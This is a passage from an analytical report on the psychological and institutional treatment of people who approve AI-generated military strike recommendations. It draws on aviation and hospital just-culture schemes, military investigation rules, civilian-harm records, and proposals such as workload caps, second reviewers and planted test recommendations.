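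Larson's and Miller's stories are relevant to approvers because both men were part of a system in which other people chose and vouched for the targets. Neither man is known to have worked with AI recommendations, and Larson's case does not centre on a single wrongful approval.

The same is true of many of the troops involved in American strikes, which began in September 2025, on boats that the Trump administration says carry drugs. Legal experts have disputed whether the strikes are lawful. Philipps estimates that hundreds of personnel could be affected, including intelligence analysts, linguists, drone crews and staff who nominate boats as targets. After the first strike, two survivors held on to the wreckage for nearly an hour before a second missile killed them. Strike teams typically watch such scenes on high-definition video.

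Philipps's article discusses the risk of moral injury but doesn't document any cases. No service members had spoken publicly by December 2025, although a few had contacted groups that offer independent legal advice. We can infer little from this silence about how service members feel. Brenner Fissell, a law professor who helps run one of these groups, said that anyone who refused an order they thought illegal would probably face charges at once, long before a court decided whether they were right. Peter Kilner, a former infantry officer who studies moral injury, said it can take hold "much later, after everyone else has moved on".

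The DoW Office of Inspector General (2026) announced in May that it would evaluate how Southern Command, which oversees the boat strikes, selects and engages targets. The evaluation may clarify how the approvals work, but it won't necessarily examine the health of the people who do the targeting.

### How a response can feel like betrayal

The psychologist Jennifer Freyd uses the term *institutional betrayal* for harm that an institution does to people who depend on it, including by failing to respond properly when something goes wrong. Approvers depend on their organisation more than most employees do, because they trust it to ensure that the intelligence is sound and the strike is lawful, and secrecy rules may prevent them from discussing a mistake with anyone outside.

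An analyst who sees children on the video after a strike, and then hears a spokesman say that it killed only militants, can't correct him in public. If she stays silent, she may feel part of a lie as well as a killing. The Pentagon took 19 days to admit that the Kabul strike had killed only civilians. Any member of the strike team who recognised the mistake sooner would have had to stay silent in public until then, though none has publicly described this experience.

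Scapegoating would hurt in a different way, by making one person answer for other people's choices. An airman reprimanded for firing on the hospital in Kunduz, for example, might accept that he had misidentified the building but still resent the punishment if nobody was held responsible for sending him on the mission without the no-strike list. Punishment is fair if it matches what each person did and could have known. Centcom disciplined a general as well as the crew, but without the names and individual findings, outsiders can't tell whether it divided the blame fairly.

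Silence about a mistake can spare an approver guilt only if they never find out, and people often do. Miller realised what had happened when a dead man's name returned to the list. Afterwards, he said, "We could no longer trust that the intelligence was good." Without an explanation, his team had reason to doubt the next target too. With an honest one, they might have learned what had gone wrong and whether anyone had fixed it.

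Someone who had objected to a strike could also feel betrayed if the organisation treated it as nobody's fault and punished no one, while a colleague who had approved the strike might be grateful.

The evidence that betrayal makes moral injury worse comes mainly from clinical experience and from surveys taken at one point in time. Colon Rivera and colleagues surveyed drone personnel and found that support from leaders was related mainly to feelings of betrayal. Poor support may have caused those feelings, but people who already felt betrayed may have rated their leaders more harshly. Researchers do not appear to have followed strike personnel from a mistake through the official response, which would help separate the effect of the response from the effect of the deaths.

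## Can reporting without automatic punishment work where mistakes kill?

Approvers have little reason to volunteer what they know if they expect their organisation to find a scapegoat or cover up a mistake. Aviation and medicine have spent decades developing schemes that let people report honest mistakes without punishment but still discipline those who are reckless. This protection seems to bring in more reports, some of which reveal dangers that might otherwise stay hidden, but whether it reduces deaths is much less certain. No study appears to have tested such a scheme on people who approve AI targeting recommendations, so the evidence comes from pilots, air traffic controllers and hospital staff.

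### Sorting mistakes by what the person knew

Safety specialists call this approach a *just culture*. In *Conversation With David Marx, JD*, an interview published by the US health agency AHRQ, Marx separates three kinds of behaviour. *Human error* is inadvertent, like drifting over the speed limit. *At-risk behaviour* is a shortcut people have persuaded themselves is fine, such as giving a drug without checking the patient's identity twice. *Reckless behaviour* is consciously ignoring a serious and unjustifiable risk. Intentional harm is a matter for criminal investigators.

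Some hospitals turn these distinctions into a flow chart. UMMS (2020), a hospital group in Maryland, uses one to tell its managers to console a person who made a human error, coach one who took a risky shortcut, and consider corrective action against one who was reckless. In all three cases, it also tells them to look for a failure in the system.

The *Just Culture Guide* (2017) adds two questions. The first is whether an employee who knowingly broke a procedure had a "good faith, but mistaken belief" that the risk was insignificant or justifiable. The second, the *substitution test*, is whether a comparable person in the same position would have done the same thing. If so, replacing the employee probably won't prevent the next mistake.

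### Three approvers and a clinic

Suppose software recommends a strike on a former weapons store that has been a clinic for three years. An analyst, a targeting officer and a commander all accept the recommendation, and the strike kills several patients.

The analyst did every check the procedure required. The database still listed a weapons store, with no date for the entry, and she couldn't open the system that held the recent satellite images. Another trained analyst would almost certainly have accepted the record too. The approval was still wrongful, because the organisation had the images, but this analyst was not at fault. Her manager should console her and get the database fixed.

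The targeting officer was supposed to look at a recent image before signing. He didn't, and neither did anyone else on his shift, because the images took six minutes to load and the commander expected a decision in four. The officer knew he was breaking a rule but probably thought the risk was small, since he had never heard of the shortcut causing harm. Skipping the image was therefore at-risk behaviour, which calls for coaching. Sacking him would achieve little, because his replacement would face the same four-minute limit.

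But passing the substitution test doesn't make the shortcut acceptable, because a whole shift can be careless. If investigators coach the officer and leave the time limit in place, they have missed the more important decision, which was to set that limit.

The commander saw a note saying "possible clinic, recheck" and approved the strike anyway. If the software attached that note to hundreds of targets a day and nearly all were false alarms, he may honestly have believed this was another one. If an analyst had written it about this particular building, and he had time to ask her about it, he was probably reckless and should face a disciplinary inquiry, and perhaps a criminal one.

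Suppose also that the officer had reported the skipped checks a week before the strike. A protected reporting scheme would stop his commander from using that report to punish him. An investigator could still find the missing checks in the software's logs, and the scheme would not protect the commander if he had committed a crime.

The three cases seem easy to tell apart because the example includes what everyone was thinking. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, argues in *A Just Culture in Your Organization* that sorting other people's behaviour is "only apparently simple", because it depends on assumptions about their intentions and choices. Hindsight bias would also make it harder to believe that the commander thought the note was a false alarm.

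It also matters who does the sorting. If the commander's superior had demanded the fast pace, he might prefer to call the whole thing an honest error, or to blame the officer. An organisation can also wrongly believe it has a just culture. *The Differences Between Human Error, At-Risk Behavior, and Reckless Behavior*, from the American patient-safety organisation ECRI, reports that healthcare managers often say they have a just culture although direct observation suggests otherwise.

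### How NASA protects pilots who report

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low they were cleared to fly. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

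The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a national reporting programme the following April. It soon arranged for NASA to receive the reports because it expected people to report more openly to an agency that couldn't punish them. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains how the system works.

A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude can send NASA a form describing what happened. A strip on the form has the pilot's name and contact details, so NASA's staff can ask questions. They then stamp the strip, return it as a receipt without keeping a copy, and delete anything else that might identify the people involved. According to the FAA, NASA has never breached the confidentiality of anyone who filed a report.

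The FAA may still learn about the mistake from another source, such as radar, and find that the pilot broke a rule. But it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA had not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
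- The pilot sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they became aware of it or should have.

The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes, and NASA tells people not to send it reports about them. If someone does, NASA forwards the report to the relevant agency with the reporter's name attached.

This limit is a problem for anyone who wants to copy the system for targeting. The same rule would protect an analyst who found the clinic in time, or an officer who admitted to a skipped check that had harmed nobody, but it would not protect anything the three approvers said about the strike that killed the patients.

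### Two investigations after a military crash

The US military protects some testimony even when people have died. After a serious crash, the Air Force can run two investigations. A safety board tries to prevent the next crash and may promise witnesses confidentiality. A legal board gathers evidence for purposes such as lawsuits, discipline and public release. Air Combat Command's *Air Force Safety and Mishap Investigations* says the safety board gives its factual findings to the legal board, whose report is public, but withholds the confidential testimony and its own deliberations.

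The Department of Defense's *Mishap Notification, Investigation, Reporting, and Record Keeping* (2011, amended 2019) bars commanders from using protected safety information to discipline anyone. Investigators may promise confidentiality only when it is needed to get frank answers, and they must make each promise explicitly and individually. If a witness repeats the same account to the legal board, that second statement isn't protected. The safety and legal investigations must use different staff.

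If the safety board finds that a crime helped cause the crash, it has to suspend its work, preserve the evidence and alert criminal investigators. The official who set up the board then decides whether it can continue.

American courts have accepted this arrangement, partly because releasing the analysis could make investigators less candid, according to The Mobility Forum's *The DoD Safety Privilege*. But outsiders can't check the analysis. Even the leaders of the congressional armed services committees can read the protected parts only during a briefing, and they can't make them public.

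The Department of Defense requires both kinds of investigation for friendly fire. An approver who mistakenly targeted American soldiers might therefore be able to speak to safety investigators in confidence, but it is less clear whether one who mistakenly targeted an Afghan family could. The instruction has a special category for civilian deaths, but staff must notify the US workplace-safety regulator about them, which suggests that the category was meant for employees.

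### Do more reports mean fewer accidents?

Protecting people who report their mistakes can greatly increase reporting. Denmark changed its law in 2001 so that air traffic controllers could report mistakes confidentially and, with some exceptions, without punishment. Nørbjerg's *The Creation of an Aviation Safety Reporting Culture in Danish Air Traffic Control* records a rise from about 15 reports a year to more than 900 in the first year. Presumably, controllers were reporting a larger share of their mistakes.

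Showing that the reports prevented crashes is much harder. Fatal airline accidents in the United States have become far rarer since 1975, but in that time airlines also adopted better engines, simulators and devices that warn crews when they are too close to the ground. Researchers have no comparable group of American airlines without protected reporting to use as a control.

As on Edmondson's hospital wards, the number of reports is a poor measure of safety. A pilot who expects a penalty has more reason to send a report. Fewer than 20% of the reports NASA receives enter its database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*. The system is therefore better at finding hazards than at measuring how common they are.

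That can still be valuable. A single report about the approach to Washington might have saved 92 people if it had reached the right crew. One analyst's report that a targeting database hides the dates of its entries would be worth acting on, even if nobody knew how many entries were wrong.

### What happens to clinicians after an error

Medicine has more evidence about the people who make mistakes. In 2000 the physician Albert Wu used the term *second victim* for a clinician traumatised by an error, the first victim being the patient. According to *Understanding the Second Victim Phenomenon Among Healthcare Workers in an Italian Hospital*, some second victims recover and become better at their jobs, some carry on with guilt and a constant fear of further mistakes, and some leave the profession.

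Estimates of how many clinicians experience this vary widely. *Second Victim Phenomenon in an Austrian Hospital* (Krommer, Ablöscher et al., 2023) found that 43% of 966 respondents at a Vienna hospital had felt this way at least once. Only about a third of staff who received the questionnaire completed it, so the true rate may be quite different. *Feelings of being a second victim among Spanish midwives and obstetricians* reported a figure of 62.6% among 719 people.

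*The second victim phenomenon in Japan* covered 884 people who had been involved in a harmful event or had observed one. About 30% of those involved reported psychological distress, as did 25% of the observers. This small gap suggests that people who only observe a mistake may need help too. In targeting, they could include the staff who review the video after a strike.

These surveys can't show how long distress after an error lasted, or how many respondents were already distressed before it, because they questioned people at a single point in time. A 2023 review, *Second victim syndrome in intensive care unit healthcare workers*, found only five suitable studies, three of them by the same German team, and all five had this weakness.

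Two older American studies looked at whether distress leads to more errors. West and colleagues (2006), in *Association of Perceived Medical Errors With Resident Distress and Empathy*, surveyed 184 junior doctors every three months. About a third reported at least one major error. After reporting an error, doctors had about three times the odds of screening positive for depression at the next survey. Doctors who were more burned out were also more likely to report an error in the following three months. Distress and errors may therefore each increase the other, but the doctors were judging their own errors, and a depressed doctor may be quicker to call a decision a mistake.

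Fahrenkopf and colleagues avoided that problem by having other people look for the errors in *Rates of Medication Errors Among Depressed and Burnt Out Residents* (2008). They studied 123 junior doctors at three children's hospitals. The 24 who were depressed averaged 1.55 medication errors each a month, compared with 0.25 for the others. Burnout made no detectable difference. The study recorded only 45 errors, so the true gap could be much larger or smaller than sixfold. The study also can't show whether the depression caused the errors.

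If the same is true of approvers, a distressed analyst who goes straight back on shift after a wrongful approval might be more likely to make another. But judging targets is very different from prescribing drugs, so the finding may not apply. Automatically removing distressed analysts from duty would also lead them to hide their distress, as the grounding rules have apparently led some pilots to do.

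### Peer support and telling patients the truth

Some hospitals train staff to support colleagues after an error. Edrees and colleagues (2016) described one such programme in *Implementing the RISE Second Victim Support Programme at the Johns Hopkins Hospital*. The programme received 119 calls involving around 500 people over about four years. The supporters judged 88% of the conversations successful, but they were rating their own work and the study had no comparison group.

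Moran and colleagues later estimated in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of a Support Program for Nursing Staff* that the hospital saved $22,576 for each nurse who used the programme, because fewer would quit or take time off. The estimate relied partly on what nurses said they would do, so it is encouraging but not proof. Neither study measured later errors.

The University of Michigan's hospitals tried something different with patients. From 2001 they began to investigate possible errors promptly, tell patients what had happened, apologise and offer compensation if the care had been unreasonable. They continued to defend care that they thought was reasonable. Kachalia and colleagues (2010), in *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program*, compared the years before and after the change:

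| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per month, per 100,000 patient encounters | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits per month, per 100,000 patient encounters | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |
| Average cost per lawsuit | $405,921 | $228,308 |

Admitting mistakes didn't bring the surge in lawsuits that hospital lawyers might have feared. But malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan for part of the period, and the study had no control group. *Effects of a Communication-and-Resolution Program on Hospitals' Malpractice Claims and Costs* (Kachalia and colleagues, 2018) later compared four Massachusetts hospitals that had similar programmes with other hospitals. It reported that some outcomes improved at some of the four and that liability didn't get worse. Both studies measured claims and costs, which are weak evidence of whether patients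 became safer or clinicians less distressed.

### The objection to "second victim"

Many patients and families dislike Wu's term. In *Abandon the Term "Second Victim"* (2019), Clarkson, Haskell and colleagues, several of them bereaved by medical errors, called on hospitals to stop using it. They argue that a clinician who calls himself a victim makes the harm sound like bad luck, when it may have been preventable and partly his own doing. The term also ranks him next to the person he injured and ahead of that person's family.

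Defenders of the term reply that it draws attention to suffering that hospitals long ignored. That may have justified coining it, but hospitals can help a distressed nurse without calling her a victim. The objection is even stronger in targeting. An analyst who helped to kill a family may need a psychologist, but the surviving relatives would have good reason to resent hearing him called a victim of the same strike.

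### The people harmed are outsiders

A pilot who hides a dangerous mistake might die because of the next one, and a hospital that hides one might be sued by the patient. An approver usually faces neither risk. People harmed by a strike rarely have a lawyer or a vote in the country that carried it out, and they may not know whom to tell.

Without evidence from outside the military, an armed force may not discover that it has made a mistake. RAND's *Trying to Forestall the Next Civilian Casualty Horror* (2022) compares two counts of civilians killed by the US-led coalition in Iraq and Syria in 2019. The Pentagon reported 22 deaths, while the monitoring group Airwars estimated between 465 and 1,113. In an earlier case, the military dismissed reports of deaths at a school near Raqqa because the people crushed inside weren't visible from its aircraft. It accepted the reports only after civilian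 organisations supplied evidence from the ground.

*“Mistakes” in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) draws on the military's assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties. One report concerned a bombed funeral in Mosul. An officer searched the records for strikes on the nearest cemetery, found none and closed the case, although a still from the attached video showed the entrance to a house. In another case, the coalition said it had carried out no strikes near a home where three civilians had died, but its own experts had located one 30 metres away.

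Approvers can't report mistakes they never hear about, so protecting their reports would not reveal those mistakes. A reporting scheme for targeting also needs to accept evidence from residents, journalists and charities, and to have someone with the language skills and time to follow it up. RAND describes relatively junior officers handling hundreds of reports a day with little training.

An armed force could adapt Michigan's approach by acknowledging a death and paying the family compensation without first deciding which individual was at fault. Relatives would get an answer while the other inquiries continue, and the approver would have less reason to fear that an apology to the family implied the approver was to blame. The US Congress already lets the Pentagon spend up to $3 million a year on payments to civilians harmed by its operations, but the Pentagon reported making none in 2020.

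Paying families without giving them an explanation could look like buying their silence. Families may also want a punishment that the evidence doesn't support, and no reporting scheme can resolve that.

### Secrecy makes it easier to hide mistakes

NASA is separate from the FAA, and the Air Force publishes its legal boards' reports. Targeting often has neither this independence nor this openness. Hathaway and Khan found that units often investigated their own strikes. One special operations unit cleared itself over a strike near Raqqa in a single paragraph saying it had found no evidence of civilian casualties. The Pentagon listed 130 records during Khan's legal battle to obtain them, and she found that 68 concerned incidents with missing or incomplete files.

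In such a setting, protecting testimony could make matters worse by giving a unit one more reason to withhold it. An Australian inquiry found that special forces had unlawfully killed 39 people in Afghanistan. Outsiders failed to detect the killings for years because of the units' culture of silence. Confidential reporting might have helped an honest soldier in those units, but only if the report went to someone outside them.

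Outside reviewers can hold security clearances, so secrecy doesn't rule out independent checking. They could follow the Air Force's division by publishing the facts of a strike and withholding witnesses' confidential statements and sensitive intelligence. The Dutch government has allowed this kind of scrutiny, though very late. In June 2015, Dutch jets bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, setting off explosions that killed at least 70 civilians. An independent commission published its findings in January 2025. Ceasefire Centre for Civilian Rights (2025) has since drawn lessons for Britain from the case.

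Reviewers also need to look at more than one strike at a time. Larry Lewis, who has analysed thousands of US strikes, said in PBS's *How negligence, systemic issues lead to civilian casualties from U.S. airstrikes* that he had seen the same patterns "over and over again". RAND recommends adapting the Air Force's non-punitive safety investigations to civilian harm, because the existing assessments could establish what had happened but not why.

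### Sometimes nobody broke a rule

An error-reporting scheme is of little use when the rules allowed the deaths. According to the Lavender officers, the army at first accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on one junior militant. An officer who approved such a strike on the right man, with an accurate estimate of the deaths, would have had no error to report.

Like Crawford, Just Security's *Tragic Mistakes* traces civilian deaths to flawed laws and policies as well as individual error. The flow charts start with what an employee did, so managers who use them carelessly can easily forget whoever wrote the rule.

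One answer is to let people report harm as well as error. An approver could then say that a target met every requirement but that she still thought the strike was wrong. A reviewer who received 50 such reports would have good evidence that the rule needed changing. But a safety office can't overrule a government that has knowingly accepted the deaths these strikes cause, so the decision would still rest with politicians, and with courts if it was unlawful.

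### The law may require punishment

Reporting without automatic punishment is hardest to reconcile with the duty to prosecute crimes. States that have joined the Geneva Conventions must investigate suspected *grave breaches*, which include the wilful killing of protected civilians, and prosecute those responsible. An armed force therefore can't promise immunity for such a crime in exchange for a report.

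The line between error and crime is also in dispute. International courts have not been entirely consistent, but Hathaway and Khan argue that recklessness can be enough for some war crimes, including wilful killing. They say US guidance doesn't reflect this, and that the Pentagon's 1,206-page law-of-war manual never directly addresses intent. The commander who ignored the note about the clinic might therefore get a reprimand from his own force for conduct that an international court could treat as a war crime.

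A safety specialist might call the targeting officer's skipped check at-risk behaviour and coach him, while a prosecutor might ask whether he knew the check existed to prevent this kind of death. His colleagues' habits would help explain what he did, but they don't remove the legal duty to verify a target.

Even so, prosecuting more people wouldn't necessarily make strikes safer. Hathaway argues in the reform proposals, which she wrote alone, that punishing individuals won't correct faulty systems, because often no single person is responsible for them. She suggests disciplining people who fail to keep proper records of strikes. A rule about saving the video gives troops no reason to hesitate in battle, whereas armies worry that punishing bad strikes will make them hesitate when they need to act.

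The Air Force's two investigations seem a better model than NASA's system for strikes that kill civilians, because they don't exclude fatal cases. A safety team could ask the officer in confidence why his shift skipped the check, and get the loading time or the four-minute limit changed within days. A separate legal team could use the logs, the images and its own interviews to decide whether the commander had committed a crime.

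The force would have to state the exceptions before anyone made a report. They might cover intentional harm, knowingly ignoring a specific warning, and falsifying or destroying records. If the exceptions were vague, honest approvers would stay silent. If they covered every broken rule, the officer would not be protected when reporting the habit that the safety team most needed to hear about.

Confidentiality could still conflict with the need for a fair trial. Suppose the officer told the safety team, in confidence, that the commander had never seen the note. If the commander then went on trial, that statement might help to clear him. The Department of Defense lets a judge examine protected testimony privately and order the release of limited parts if a fair trial requires it. An honest investigator would therefore have to tell the officer, before he answered, that confidentiality was not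 absolute.

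## How can an organisation protect both its approvers and their checks?

An honest investigation helps only after something has gone wrong, but an organisation can act earlier by changing how many recommendations an approver handles, what she sees on her screen and what happens when she rejects a recommendation. Some changes, such as a lighter workload, probably protect her and improve her checking. Others could protect her but make her checking worse. For example, convincing her that every target is evil might spare her some guilt but make her slower to notice a civilian on the list.

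The table lists the main measures roughly in the order an approver would meet them. *Direct* evidence would come from people who approve AI target recommendations. *Borrowed* evidence comes from other kinds of work, such as airport security. An *untested* measure rests on reasoning or a few accidents. None of the measures has direct evidence, though armed forces may have run unpublished trials.

| When | Measure | Evidence | Main cost or risk |
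|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Cap on reviews per shift | Borrowed, mixed | More staff or fewer targets |
| Before | Minimum evidence for approval | Untested | Delay, box-ticking |
| Before | Visible data age and uncertainty | Borrowed for uncertainty, untested for age | Cluttered screens |
| Before | Training on the system's known failures | Borrowed, mixed | Overconfidence |
| Before | Written statement of what the software doesn't check | Untested | Nobody reads it |
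| During | Refusal without a superior's consent | Untested | Missed valid targets |
| During | Independent second review | Untested | Each reviewer relies on the other |
| During | Planted false recommendations | Borrowed, fairly strong | A planted target could reach a weapon |
| After | Feedback on outcomes | Borrowed | Distress |
| After | Prompt contact after an error | Borrowed, weak | The wrong kind of session may do harm |
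| After | Known investigation procedure | Untested | Broken promises |

### Before a decision

The European Union already limits airport screeners, who search X-ray images of bags for weapons, to 20 minutes of screening at a time. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, tested whether they need to stop so soon. In the laboratory, screeners kept up their performance for an hour, with or without breaks, though the longer session may have caused more distress. In a four-month field study, their detection rate fell over time only when they checked many images a minute. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre, describes an earlier airport study in which detection under a high workload dropped by 2% after ten minutes and then fell faster.

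For approvers, a limit on recommendations per hour may therefore matter more than a limit on hours at the screen. The right number is unknown, because judging a warehouse takes much longer than judging a suitcase. Devitt also cites workplace research showing that demanding jobs are more stressful when people have little control over them, so a cap might do more good if approvers could also set their own pace and order of work. But a cap that allowed even ten minutes per name would mean hundreds of shifts to review a list as long as Lavender's.

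A minimum-evidence rule could require a recent image and one source besides the software's own record before anyone approves a building. Under such a rule, someone at Minab would have had to look for the images that showed a school. An approver could still open the image and barely look at it.

The screen should also show both the date of each source and the date someone entered it. Otherwise a recommendation the software produced this morning can look current even though it rests on a ten-year-old record. Devitt wants confident-sounding systems to disclose their limits, but she cites research showing that explanations can add mental effort without improving decisions. A date next to the recommendation is probably more useful than a page of caveats. She also describes a proposal from the Center for Naval Analyses, an American research organisation that studied more than 2,000 incidents of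 civilian harm. Under the proposal, software would compare new images with those used for an earlier estimate of civilian harm and warn staff if people had moved in since.

Training can teach users about failures they would not guess. Devitt gives the example of an AI system that learned to predict severe COVID-19 from chest scans. Sicker patients had more often been scanned lying down, so the system learned to treat lying down as a sign of severe illness. A doctor who knows this can give less weight to the prediction when a patient was scanned lying down. Practice on the system's own past mistakes seems more promising than a general warning or a short introduction to AI, neither of which looked reliable in the experiments on deference.

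Some of Centcom's staff believed that Maven would flag stale intelligence. A written statement of what the software does *not* check might have corrected them. It should also name the person responsible for each missing check. Devitt looked at Palantir's public demonstration of another military product, its Artificial Intelligence Platform, and found no explanation of how users could verify the language model's output. The demonstration was a marketing video, so paying customers may get better guidance.

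### Devitt's questions and a workplace-risk scorecard

Organisations can look for such weaknesses before they put a system into service. Devitt adapts the *critical decision method*, an interview technique in which researchers take someone back through a decision step by step. Her additional questions cover responsibility, freedom to decide and ability to decide. In simpler words, they include:

- When did you stop feeling responsible for the decision?
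- When could you use your own judgement, and when couldn't you?
- When did you lack the skills or knowledge to decide?

Each set also includes a question about what caused the feeling. After a simulated strike on a warehouse, a lawyer might answer that she felt responsible throughout but not capable, because she couldn't open the intercepts. The organisation could then give her access. An analyst might say that he stopped feeling responsible once the software had ranked the target, which would be a reason to change the screen or the training.

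Devitt reports no trial of these questions. People can feel free and capable while following bad advice, so an organisation would need to compare approvers' answers with how well they detect errors. She suggests that the answers may help predict how a later inquiry would assign responsibility. If so, approvers have good reason to answer guardedly unless the organisation promises not to use their answers against them.

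Her other tool is a scorecard for the risks of AI at work, which researchers developed for the workplace-safety regulator in New South Wales, Australia. They drew on published research and consulted AI experts, safety professionals, regulators and employers. Users rate risks while an organisation is planning a system, developing it and using it. Devitt matches some of the risks with military examples, which suggest questions such as:

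- After months without an incident, have people stopped doing checks that used to be routine?
- Has anyone started using the software for something else, such as picking targets with a tool built to spot passing civilians?
- Are analysts losing the ability to judge a target without it?
- Can staff test a recommendation outside the system before they pass it on?

The people the researchers consulted expected AI's greatest effects on workers to be psychological. But the scorecard is for civilian workplaces, and a safety regulator has little power over a war. Devitt cites a 2013 UK Supreme Court judgment, which held that a breach of the duty of care is easier to establish in decisions about training and equipment made before deployment than in decisions made in the field. British forces may therefore have a legal reason to assess these risks early.

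### Refusing a target and getting a second opinion

In the earlier model of an approver who fears blame, checking protected her only if she could safely refuse. An organisation could let her refusal stop a target without her commander's consent. If the commander still wanted the target, he could send it to a new reviewer who hadn't seen her verdict. If troops were under fire, he might be allowed to overrule her in his own name, with his reasons recorded. He would then be responsible for the decision.

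Without a rule like this, whoever argues hardest may win a disagreement. In *Avengers in Wrath* (Blair and House, 2017), Dave Blair, who flew gunships and then drones for the US Air Force, recalls a shouting match in an operations centre about whether a target was valid. He favoured the strike. A junior analyst might soon give way in such an argument, even if she were right.

Devitt uses a civilian accident to show the value of a second person. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The software failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and the only person in the car was on her phone. Until 2017, Uber had put two people in each car, one to drive and one to look out for hazards. By the time it removed the second person, the cars rarely made mistakes, so the driver had long stretches with little to do and nobody to talk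 to. A second person might have seen Herzberg, but one accident can't show how much a second person would usually help.

In targeting, a second reviewer who reads the same database entry adds little, as Minab showed. The second reviewer should use at least one different source and decide before seeing the first reviewer's answer.

### Planting errors to see who catches them

Airports project pictures of guns, knives and bombs onto the X-ray images of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. When a screener presses a button to report a suspicious item, the system immediately shows whether it was one of these pictures. The practice measures how well screeners detect threats. It also shows them threats more often, which helps because people are worse at finding things they seldom see.

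Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million of these tests on 728 screeners at a European airport. Screeners who caught more fictional threats were also more likely to catch testers who tried to smuggle real prohibited items past them. An earlier study had found this link in one dataset but not another.

A targeting organisation could similarly plant false recommendations, such as a clinic with an out-of-date record. Building a convincing folder for each one would be harder than adding a gun to a picture of a suitcase. The organisation would also need a reliable safeguard to keep planted targets from reaching a strike crew, because an approver might miss the error and approve a strike on a real clinic.

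Suppose a team reviews 200 recommendations, of which 10 are planted errors. It catches 4 of the 10, a detection rate of 40%, and rejects 2 of the other 190, a false-rejection rate of about 1%. The second figure assumes that all 190 were valid. If the software made a real mistake among them, one of those rejections may have been correct.

The team approved 194 of the 200 recommendations, or 97%. That figure alone shows nothing about the quality of its checks, because very different teams could have the same approval rate:

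| | Planted errors caught, of 10 | Others rejected, of 190 | Approval rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This team | 4 | 2 | 97% | 40% |
| A worse team | 0 | 6 | 97% | 0% |
| A better team | 6 | 0 | 97% | 60% |

The team that caught four of the ten planted errors was clearly doing some checking, although it missed the other six. A team that rejected six recommendations at random would catch only 0.3 planted errors on average. The 97% approval rate is therefore not enough to show that all three teams were rubber stamps.

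Ten planted errors are too few to measure the team's detection rate precisely. The team caught four, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 74%, so the team might usually miss most errors or catch most of them. If it had caught 40 out of 100, the interval would be about 30% to 50%.

A higher detection rate doesn't always mean better judgement either. Suppose that after a scandal the team catches 7 of the 10 planted errors but also rejects 30 of the other 190 recommendations. It may simply have become readier to refuse. Buser recommends a measure that separates skill from this readiness. Leaving out a constant, it is

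z(H) − 0.6 × z(F),

where H is the detection rate, F is the false-rejection rate, and z converts each rate into a position on the standard normal curve. Before the scandal, the team scores −0.25 + 1.38 = 1.13. Afterwards it scores 0.52 + 0.60, or about 1.13 again. On this measure, its skill hasn't changed. The 0.6 comes from research on X-ray images, however, and may be wrong for target folders.

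Judging individuals takes many more tests. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 fictional threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. They advise at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, if the result affects someone's job. By the standard formula they use, reaching 0.9 would take nearly 400 planted errors per person. If one recommendation in 20 contained a planted error, each approver would have to review almost 8,000 recommendations. Ten planted errors per person would give a reliability of only about 0.2, even if approvers differed as much as screeners do.

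Pooled results are therefore more useful for comparing shifts, screens or rules than for punishing a particular analyst. They could also show whether a second reviewer helps. Two reviewers who each caught 40% of errors independently would together catch 64%, but if the same outdated record misled both, the second might catch nothing the first had missed.

### After a decision

Planted errors give approvers quick feedback, which real strikes seldom do. An organisation could also tell approvers what it later learned from surveillance, investigators or local residents, including after accurate hits. The evidence for this comes mainly from a different setting, the forecasting tournament, where people could see how events had turned out.

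Feedback can hurt the person who receives it. Devitt suggests that AI could limit how long staff watch disturbing footage, or divide it among a team. An analyst who mistook a clinic for a weapons store could learn of her mistake from a written account, without watching the video of the bodies. But hiding too much could leave her detached from the consequences of her approvals. Devitt thinks people should feel responsible without taking on more blame than their part in the decision warrants, and she leaves each country to decide how much its staff should see.

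After a serious error, someone should contact the approver promptly, explain what will happen next and offer help. That help shouldn't automatically be a counselling session. *Moral injury prevention and intervention* (Williamson, Kothari and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that linked generic debriefing after traumatic events with negative outcomes. Staff found help after such events more acceptable in a group led by someone credible who knew their work. Nobody knows whether such help prevents moral injury.

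Before any error happens, approvers should also know who would investigate it, what they could say in confidence and when they would hear the result. A just culture depends on such promises. Williamson and colleagues warn that an organisation may do more harm if it claims to have learned from an event but doesn't carry out the recommendations, because staff may see this as another betrayal.

### Psychologists, chaplains and rest

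Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, a centre for US drone operations, has a Human Performance Team of chaplains, psychologists and behavioural health specialists. Sixta Rinehart (2026) interviewed some of the staff there for *Remote Battlefields, Real Wounds*. The team gives crews presentations on the psychology of killing, when war is just and why a strike takes place. The talks are optional, but units often ask for them when crews change over.

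Sixta Rinehart recommends giving support staff official access to mission details, because fear of losing their security clearance can keep crew members silent. She also recommends regular counselling for new sensor operators from the day they arrive, as some join the military at 17. A chaplain at Creech advised colleagues to spend time with the unit, try the training simulators and avoid being "too theological", since many young crew members have no religion. Sixta Rinehart's interviews show what these services do, but not whether they prevent illness.

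Chaplains are also starting to consider AI. In September 2026, some chaplains with US Army Europe and Africa attended a small conference where, Campbell reports, the training covered how automated systems could leave troops less time to think about the moral consequences of their actions.

Blair wrote his recommendations with Karen House, who had counselled drone crews. They want crews to have:

- as much information as possible about their targets, and training in moral reasoning
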